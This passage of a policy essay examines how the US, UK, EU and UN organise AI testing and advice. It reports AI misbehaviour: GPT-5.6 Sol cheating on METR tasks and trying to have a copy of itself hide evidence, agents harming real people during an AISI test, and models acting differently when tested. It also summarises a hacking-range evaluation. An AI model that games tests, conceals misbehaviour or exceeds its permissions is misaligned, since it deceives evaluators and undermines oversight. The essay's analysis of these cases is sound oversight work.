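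David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier in 2026 and now sits on the Council, will lead the study. The Associated Press notes that his expertise was in technology investment, not in evaluating AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that he had warned that an overzealous testing process, whoever ran it, could slow deployment and innovation. He may well be right, but his study is meant to assess how dangerous the technology is, and he begins it with a known view on testing, one of the main remedies, and a background in venture capital, which gains when AI companies grow.

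A chairman with strong opinions is less of a problem if the other members disagree with him and can say so. The government should therefore publish the names of everyone who works on the study, their holdings in AI companies, and any dissents. Taylor's radiation committee had members from industry too, but a physicist from a neutral laboratory ran it.

### The White House Accord

Clayton and Cairncross also lead a working group on the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement from September. Trump had asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of systems escaping their makers' control. CNA reported that members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates.

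By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

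These companies differ slightly from those that have agreements with NIST's centre. Microsoft has a testing agreement but was not among the companies the White House named on 3 December. Meta and Nvidia were there, but neither is among the five developers with announced testing agreements.

The dates make the Accord more concrete. The January deadline falls before the Force's 120 days run out, so Clayton will have a chance to see which companies have complied. But each company picks its own auditor, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Much depends on terms that the companies will negotiate in private. An auditor who needs the company's approval before publishing would be in the same position as the Bureau of Mines when it tested leaded petrol.

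Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what role is left for government testers if companies set up their own systems or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that government testers can be more independent. A company can limit what a hired evaluator sees, or hire a different one. NIST's centre also depends on the companies for access, but not for income.

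The White House also said on 3 December that recent discoveries by AI companies did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. People will have more reason to believe this if cryptographers outside the government can check the analysis.

### Should the testers work for the White House?

The White House has taken a larger role in running the centre. CNA, citing a report in The Information, says that Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to help manage it around April. It also says that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to both men. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce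 Department.

The main argument for the move came from a White House official, who told The Information that problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the people making decisions about AI. Supporters also told the Associated Press that being close to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. These arguments have some merit, because the centre's tests had little influence on the decisions about Fable and Mythos, and the British aeronautics committee of 1909 benefited greatly from its access to the prime minister.

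Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security issue. He thinks this encourages secrecy and draws attention away from harm to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and he wants officials to explain their decisions in public.

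In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the centre's staff for their sophisticated testing. OpenAI already has a good relationship with the centre and might be less comfortable being tested by the NSA, so it has an interest in the outcome, though that does not make the argument for more money wrong.

The critics have the better evidence so far. Nobody has publicly shown that an official altered one of the centre's findings, but Cairncross and his colleagues did stop it from publishing assessments, months before the planned transfer of staff. By November the promised benefits had not appeared. The budget was still $10 million and the director's post was still vacant. Three of the centre's officials could advise on decisions from the White House while their colleagues at NIST published the results.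 The June instruction rules this out, but officials could withdraw it without moving any staff.

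## How do Britain, the European Union and international bodies arrange AI testing and advice?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is also part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it has kept publishing its test results. It is separate from the National Physical Laboratory, the standards laboratory that did the experiments for the aeronautics committee of 1909. The European Union relies more on law. Its officials can require changes to a model, and a panel of independent scientists can warn them about a model. The international bodies compare test methods and summarise research, but have no power over companies.

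### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. By the end of 2025 its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems. They seem to have considerable freedom to choose their subjects, since AISI's publications range from hacking and biology to whether chatbots misinform voters.

The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and it depends on voluntary agreements to see models before release. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's work, explains that access is often brief, which is partly why the staff decided early on to automate their tests. The institute's budget is several times that of the US centre,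 and it also funds outside research.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the institute. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung became the institute's chief technology officer in 2024, so the government was promoting someone who knew the tests well, much as Asquith did with Glazebrook.

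The institute began as a government taskforce with an outside advisory board, whose members included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of GCHQ (the British signals intelligence agency) and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US centre. They gave the new organisation expertise and contacts in government. Unlike the American reactor safeguards committee, the board did not publish its own opinions, so outsiders could not see whether its members disagreed with the staff.

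GCHQ also includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers. The NCSC reviews some of the institute's test designs, and the two bodies have published joint advice, including AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. In Britain, then, the civilian institute runs the tests and publishes the results with the NCSC's help. This is nearly the reverse of the American arrangement for covered models, in which the NSA sets the threshold and NIST is consulted. The institute may withhold details at GCHQ's request, and readers would have no way of knowing.

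### What the institute publishes

The institute has published findings that its partners probably disliked. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It has also reported its own failures. While staff were comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, some AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI released a technical report on the incident and later described how it had tightened its security.

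In July 2026 the institute published a joint evaluation with the US centre, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. The evaluation came out a month after the halt in Washington, though its result suited the American government.

Ministers use the institute's work too. In April the government wrote to business leaders about AI and hacking, and wired-gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* cites the institute's finding that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from every eight.

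The directors can also reach the prime minister, Andy Burnham. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They were "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The next day Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

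This is better access than Briggs had in 1940, but it depends on the prime minister. Another prime minister could ask for a similar letter to stay private, and an institute inside a government department would find it hard to refuse. Companies also have some influence, because they can withdraw their models. The journalist Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave the institute the power to punish companies, they might share less with it voluntarily, though Parliament could also make sharing compulsory.

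### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps.

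Zero Energy simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes separate login systems for the corporate, management and research computers, and software on the machines to block attacks. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. To succeed, it had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research computers. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately planted for the models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

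GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 to run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In the fastest run, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. The institute also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen before in its ranges.

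The most awkward caveat was that the testers had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore showed what a model could do from inside a network, but gave little evidence about whether it could get in from outside. All three models presumably had the same advantage, so the mistake probably does not explain why the two newer ones did so much better.

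The institute listed several other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the intruder.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

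However, the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or computing power, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). The institute had already found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears. A pass or a failure therefore means little unless testers report how much computing power the model could use.

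Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, wrote its companion article, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports his warning that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

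The test also became less useful as soon as the models solved it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. If the next model also succeeds every time, the success rate will not show whether that model is better, although its speed and cost may. The institute's staff now worry that new ranges could be too easy for the latest models by the time they are built. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the staff plan to run the next version of the test from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

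The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before the institute published the results, so the public could judge the decision to release it only afterwards. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that Burnham saw the results before the public did. OpenAI replied that the released version had stricter safeguards than the tested one.

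### What the National Physical Laboratory does

The National Physical Laboratory belongs to the same department as the institute but is a public corporation with its own management. Its work on AI is closer to ordinary metrology than the institute's. For example, its scientists study how to estimate the uncertainty in a machine-learning system's output, which matters when a doctor or an engineer relies on that output as a measurement. The laboratory is also a partner in the AI Standards Hub, which helps British organisations take part in writing AI standards.

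Setting up a separate institute made some sense, because Britain needed people who could attack a frontier model, and a laboratory that calibrates instruments had little reason to employ them. But the institute could probably use the laboratory's help estimating uncertainty. Eleven successes in eleven runs on one simulated network are strong evidence about that network, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of real networks that differ from it.

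### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials more power than their British counterparts have. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission chooses a scientific panel of experts to advise the office. Members must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. They elect their own chair, and they help the office develop tests and decide which models pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU.

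The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" without waiting for a question:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. It sends the AI Office the facts and its reasons, along with a contact at the developer.
3. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to investigate. It can demand documents from the developer or test the model.
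4. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission makes every decision after the alert and can reject the panel's advice. An alert could still be useful because the Act's main threshold is only a rough guide to danger. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that bring systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it, a number that developers can estimate. The panel can point out a model below the threshold that seems just as capable, and the Commission can then apply the stricter duties to that model too.

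The panel may struggle most to get evidence, since it has no laboratory and developers hold most of the relevant information. It can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, but the Commission may decline. The Act's article on alerts also does not require anyone to publish them, so the Commission could reject an alert without the public knowing, much as the AEC hoped to do with the reactor committee's letter in 1956.

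It is too early to judge the panel by its results. In the summer of 2025 the Commission invited applications for up to 60 places on the panel, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. It is uncertain whether the panel had sent an alert by early December, and the Commission would have had little time to act on one.

Companies sit on a separate advisory forum, alongside small businesses, universities and civil society groups. The Commission appoints these members for their knowledge of AI. Five European bodies have permanent seats, including the three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Forum members can openly argue for their own interests, unlike members of the scientific panel, who are supposed to have none. The forum elects two co-chairs, gives the Commission and the AI Board technical advice, and publishes an annual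 report.

The standards organisations have more influence outside the forum, because they write the detailed standards that support the Act. Once the Commission accepts a standard, officials presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A technical committee can therefore decide much of what the law means in practice, as the radiation committee did.

### The network of institutes and the UN panel

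National testing bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the EU as members, and took its present name in December 2025. Members run joint tests and try to agree on good methods. An exercise in July 2025 tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or posed a cybersecurity threat. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice. The network cannot require members to adopt a method or companies to provide models.

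Few of the national institutes belong to a measurement laboratory. The clearest case is the American centre, which is part of NIST. France's institute is a partnership of existing bodies, including the national metrology laboratory, LNE. Canada's does part of its research through the National Research Council, which also maintains the country's measurement standards. South Korea's institute is part of an electronics research institute, and Singapore's is a university centre.

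The UN has a scientific panel that covers a wider subject and does no testing. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. The secretary-general proposed the candidates, who serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The panel is to summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI once a year, without telling governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses. The institute in London had already coordinated a similar international report, which Bengio chaired. The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for countries without their own AI companies or testing institutes, but it must rely on evidence that others choose to publish.

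| Body | Who leads and appoints | Task | Money and powers | Who sees its advice | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Two directors; the government appoints its leaders | Study the risks of advanced AI | Tests models and funds research; cannot block a release | Ministers, and usually the public | Ministers; developers decide on release |
| EU scientific panel | Elected chair; the Commission appoints members | Advise on general-purpose models and warn of risks | Can send alerts; cannot restrict a model | The AI Office; publication of alerts not required | The Commission |
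| EU advisory forum | Two elected co-chairs; the Commission appoints members, apart from five permanent seats | Give technical advice on the AI Act | Cannot restrict a model | The Commission and AI Board; the public through an annual report | The Commission |
| International network | National institutes and the EU take part by agreement | Compare and improve tests | Relies on members' staff and money; cannot bind them | Members; the public through summaries | Each member |
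| UN scientific panel | Two co-chairs; the General Assembly appoints members | Summarise research on AI | Cannot test or restrict models | Governments and the public | Each government |

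## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Most bodies that test AI or advise on it share the older committees' weaknesses. Officials can ignore them, and they rely on other people for evidence. But an AI model differs from an X-ray tube or a reactor in ways that could make the older experience misleading. Nobody has a unit for measuring what a model can do, new models appear every few months, and private companies own the models and most of the information about them. The lessons about publishing advice apply fairly well, and those about measurement apply in part. The older committees' experience is least useful for dealing with a company that refuses to cooperate, because several of them worked alongside an agency that could withhold a permit or a grant.

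### Three results from one test

The radiation committee could set a limit because physicists had already agreed on the roentgen. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has tried to find a comparable measure. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An hour is the same in every laboratory, so the time horizon looks rather like a physical unit.

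METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how far AI testing is from standardized measurement. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it scored these attempts.

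| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. An employer who wants honest work would count cheating as failure, while someone worried about hackers might give the model credit for getting around the rules. Excluding the attempts, which sounds neutral, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

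METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It also thinks the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts in the supporting software and the exact wording of the task. Two careful laboratories could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and get different results.

If a law required stricter safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under the threshold by two of METR's methods and well above it by the third. Whoever wrote the scoring rules would therefore in effect decide whether the law applied.

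A deeper difficulty is that an AI model, unlike the X-rays Lauriston Taylor measured, may behave differently when it is being tested, so a clean result could mean that the model is safe or that the test has failed. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would be more worried by a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

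These are good reasons not to treat a time horizon like a dose of radiation, but the radiation committee's experience is still of some use. Doctors worked with X-rays for 33 years before they had the roentgen, and even then the committee had to choose a limit. AI testing may simply be at an earlier stage.

Testers can also learn a good deal without a unit of measurement. When they give several models the same test under the same conditions, a large difference between the models is informative, as in the British institute's Zero Energy test. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures.

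Standards laboratories routinely write down exactly how to run and score a test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data should help, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. NIST could also advise testers to always state how they scored cheating, and to give the results under the other scoring method if the choice makes a large difference. It would be worth agreeing on such methods before anyone attaches legal duties to a test score.

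### A committee that took 19 years

Congress has already put NIST's director in charge of a committee on a computer technology. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, it passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which set up the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and a Technical Guidelines Development Committee to help it write guidelines for voting machines. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, the NIST director chairs the committee and, jointly with the EAC, appoints its 14 other members, who include state election officials, specialists in access for disabled people, and engineers. NIST does research for the committee when asked. Only the EAC's commissioners can adopt the guidelines, and they need three votes out of four. The EAC's *Technical Guidelines Development Committee* (2026) shows that the arrangement was still in place in May 2026.

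The main dates come from *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton, 2023), a report for Congress, and from an EAC announcement (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | The act becomes law |
| December 2005 | The commission adopts version 1.0 of the guidelines |
| March 2015 | It adopts version 1.1, a fairly minor update |
| February 2021 | It adopts version 2.0, the current one |
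| November 2022 | It accredits the first laboratory to test machines against version 2.0 |
| July 2025 | It announces the first voting system certified to version 2.0 |

No manufacturer ever had a machine certified to version 1.1, because the commission kept accepting modifications under version 1.0. The delay left buyers with poorly secured machines. The machines that states and counties bought before 2025 met standards that were extremely weak on cybersecurity, and most were easy to hack, according to the CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* (2026), by a researcher who has studied voting machines since 2004.

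AI moves much faster than this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May the British institute, using METR's data on tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, estimated a doubling time of a little over four months. The voting law makes the commissioners wait at least 90 days for comments from two advisory boards before they vote on new guidelines, which by METR's estimate is long enough for the length of task to double.

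If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 13 times in the 53 months between the adoption of version 2.0 and the first certified machine. It would grow from one hour to about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of a person's work. The trend may not last that long, and METR's tests cannot measure tasks anywhere near 8,000 hours. But if a committee took that long over an AI standard, companies would retire every model it had studied before it finished.

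The NIST director and the committee deserve only part of the blame for the delays. From 2010 to 2014 the commission had too few members to vote, which held up both the guidelines and the accreditation of at least one laboratory. *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency* (Huseman, 2026) reports that the commission lost its quorum again in July 2026, when President Trump removed the last three commissioners. Reuters' *White House scrutinized election agency over 2020 vote before firing its leaders* says that he fired two and allowed the third to resign. The guidelines would probably have come sooner if the president and Congress had kept the seats filled.

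Stella (2026) reports in *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* that the agency's staff had nevertheless kept much of their core work going by October. This was possible partly because the executive director, not the commissioners, decides whether to certify a machine. The EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* lists several machines that manufacturers submitted under version 2.0. Without a quorum, though, nobody can adopt a new version or accredit another laboratory.

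In 2016 the voting committee proposed a promising way to go faster. The commissioners would vote only on broad principles and leave the detailed technical requirements to the staff, who could revise them as technology changed. The commission gave up this division of work after an internal legal opinion cast doubt on whether the 2002 law allowed it. Congress could explicitly allow it for AI. A law might require developers to test whether a model can break into computer networks, and let NIST's staff replace the test whenever advances in models make it outdated. The staff should have to publish each change and the reason for it, so that a minister could not quietly have a test made easier.

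A standard that is slow to develop can still be good. The researcher on the CITP Blog at first doubted that a standard could make machines more secure, but now thinks that version 2.0 has done so, partly because of a 2025 examination by Texas. Speed matters more for AI because a test can be out of date within a year. NIST and others therefore need to start on the parts that change slowly, such as how to report a result, well before they need them.

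### When a developer says no

Most of the older advisers were backed by an agency that controlled something the people they oversaw needed. In 1956 the company near Detroit needed a permit for its reactor, and in 1976 universities needed the NIH's grants. A developer needs neither a permit nor a grant to release an AI model in the United States, so it can refuse to show the model to a committee or show only what it chooses.

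METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates what a willing developer will provide. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and information about internal incidents. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report.

METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and that they should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. On paper, these terms are uncomfortably similar to those the Bureau of Mines accepted from the Ethyl Corporation in 1924. The important difference is that METR printed them at the top of its report, where readers could take them into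 account.

The companies also employ many of the people who understand the models best. A committee will be less well informed without them, but they stand to gain from its advice. The radiation committee had the same problem with the Atomic Energy Commission's scientists and never really solved it. The EU's separate panel and forum are tidier, but the panel's scientists still depend on the companies for evidence.

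Voting machine manufacturers choose the laboratory that tests their machines and pay it directly. Shanton reports that some people, worried about conflicts of interest, have proposed that manufacturers instead pay into a common fund that would cover the tests. The same idea would suit the White House Accord, under which each AI company hires its own auditor. If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, an auditor would not lose business by reporting unfavorable findings.

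When a developer declines to cooperate, a committee can say so publicly. It can also test the model after release, as any customer could, though that is too late to prevent the release. Or it can take its concerns to an agency with legal powers, as the EU's scientific panel can do by issuing a qualified alert.

Another option is to persuade customers to insist on testing. The voting guidelines are voluntary under federal law, but 37 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some or all of the federal testing programme by 2020, so a manufacturer that ignored it would have lost much of its market. Federal agencies could similarly refuse to buy AI models that NIST's centre had not tested. An AI company would face less pressure than a maker of voting machines, whose only customers are governments, and the refusal would not affect open models that people had already downloaded.

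Some developers already cooperate: five companies have signed agreements with NIST's centre, and OpenAI told METR about incidents that reflected badly on it. Developers might therefore argue that all this is unnecessary, but voluntary access is least reliable when a test might delay a valuable product, which is when the government most needs it. I think the older examples fit AI worst here, because good advice and good measurements cannot make up for the lack of a legal right to see the model.

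### The cryptography warning

On 2 December 2026 the US government had to warn people about a danger without explaining it. The NSA, the national cyber director's office and CISA announced that American AI companies had recently told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. According to The Paypers (2026), the joint statement did not name the systems affected. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and did not see an immediate and widespread threat. But in a separate advisory the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, along with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told agencies that run national security systems to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

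Nine technology companies supported the government's advice in a joint statement. One was Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that he could not give all the details yet (Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*).

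The agencies could keep the details secret and still give useful advice, because a remedy already existed. In August 2024 NIST had published three standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to resist attacks from both ordinary computers and quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve some problems far faster. One standard, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST spent eight years on the standards, which are mandatory for federal systems. A hospital or a bank could start replacing its old cryptography without knowing what the AI companies had found.

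Two days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published a related discovery that outsiders could check. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum method for solving some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which involve lattices, or grids of points in many dimensions. This was alarming because the method appeared to threaten the two standards meant to be the remedy. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, studied the papers and found that at the sizes used in the standards, the method would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The panel warned that improvements to the method could change its assessment.

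On 3 December NIST said it had reviewed Anthropic's research and still had confidence in its own standards. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards but gave no dates. The existing deadlines for the most important federal systems are the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures.

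People can believe the reassurance about Anthropic's papers because 21 cryptographers outside the government read them and explained their conclusion. For the undisclosed discoveries, people have only the word of the agencies and of companies that had been briefed. Some cryptographers will want more than that, because the NSA once let a standard with a possible back door go out under NIST's name. A few independent experts with access to the secret findings could give a second opinion. Two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing hours before Anthropic published, but legislators probably can't check the mathematics.

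The case supports the older lesson that a committee can publish its judgement and withhold the method, but it was unusually easy. If a model discovered how to make a dangerous pathogen, there might be no vaccine to recommend, and a warning without details would then worry people and give them little to act on. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, draws lessons for AI from the failed attempts to put atomic energy under international control after 1945. They think secrecy is likely to be important in any similar effort on AI, and may undermine it.

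NIST deserves credit for starting its post-quantum work around 2016, when nobody could say whether a large enough quantum computer would ever exist. The project took eight years, which was fast enough because it began a decade before the warning. NIST also chose SLH-DSA partly because it relies on different mathematics from the other two standards, so a discovery about lattices would not affect it. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* quotes NIST's director at the time, Laurie Locascio, promising backups in case of "yet unknown leaps in quantum mathematics".

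### How often do officials follow advice?

For most advisory committees, nobody has counted how often officials follow their advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, is an exception because its committees vote in public on specific products. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the FDA's final action differed from the committee's advice 22 percent of the time. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

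Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA's decisions matched 88 percent of the committee votes. The FDA approved 97 percent of the new drugs that a committee had supported and turned down 67 percent of those a committee had opposed. When it disagreed with its advisers, it was usually more lenient than they were. The two studies covered different products and years, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Timing may explain more, since a drug that the FDA first rejects and later approves can count as a disagreement or an agreement, depending on when the study's follow-up ends.

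The FDA usually follows its committees' recommendations, but this does not prove that the committees changed the agency's decisions. FDA staff and the advisers read the same clinical trials and would often have agreed anyway. The FDA also chooses which products to send to a committee and writes the questions.

However, an agency that publicly overrules its advisers can face a backlash. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, even though none of its advisers had voted that the main trial was good evidence the drug worked. Three of them resigned, and the approval became a national controversy.

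*Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, proposes the FDA as a model for overseeing the most capable AI systems. The FDA may be a good model, but the counts above apply only if governments copy the whole arrangement. A drug company has to give the FDA its evidence because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. The FDA's advisory committee then answers a narrow question using trials designed to settle it. The officials who advise on AI in Washington have no general power to keep a model off the market, and tests of AI models are much less settled than clinical trials. These officials could accept all of an AI committee's advice without affecting what companies release.

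Officials also have to be willing to use their power. The Election Assistance Commission can decertify a voting system, but Reuters found that it had never done so in 24 years.

### Three proposals for the United States

In 2026 members of Congress and outside groups proposed several ways to repair the American arrangements. Three of the proposals differ in what they would change: who leads, who chooses the experts, what the experts are asked, what they can spend or forbid, who sees their advice and who can overrule it.

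The House science committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill that would put NIST's testing centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre receives now. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

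The bill would mainly give the centre more money and prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing it on his own. But the centre would remain part of NIST, and its staff would still answer to the secretary and the president, who could overrule them. Officials stopped the centre from publishing in June 2026 without changing its budget. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two of them that month about reports of the halt (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). A legal duty to publish assessments, with an exception for dangerous details, would protect the centre better than another $10 million. Congress did something similar for the reactor committee in 1957.

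Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine the centre with restrictions on state AI laws. Those restrictions could leave NIST's AI standards voluntary, a problem the draft's supporters may not have considered. The radiation committee's limits and the voting guidelines both became binding largely because states wrote them into their own laws. If Congress stops states from doing the same with NIST's AI standards, it should give some federal body the power to enforce them.

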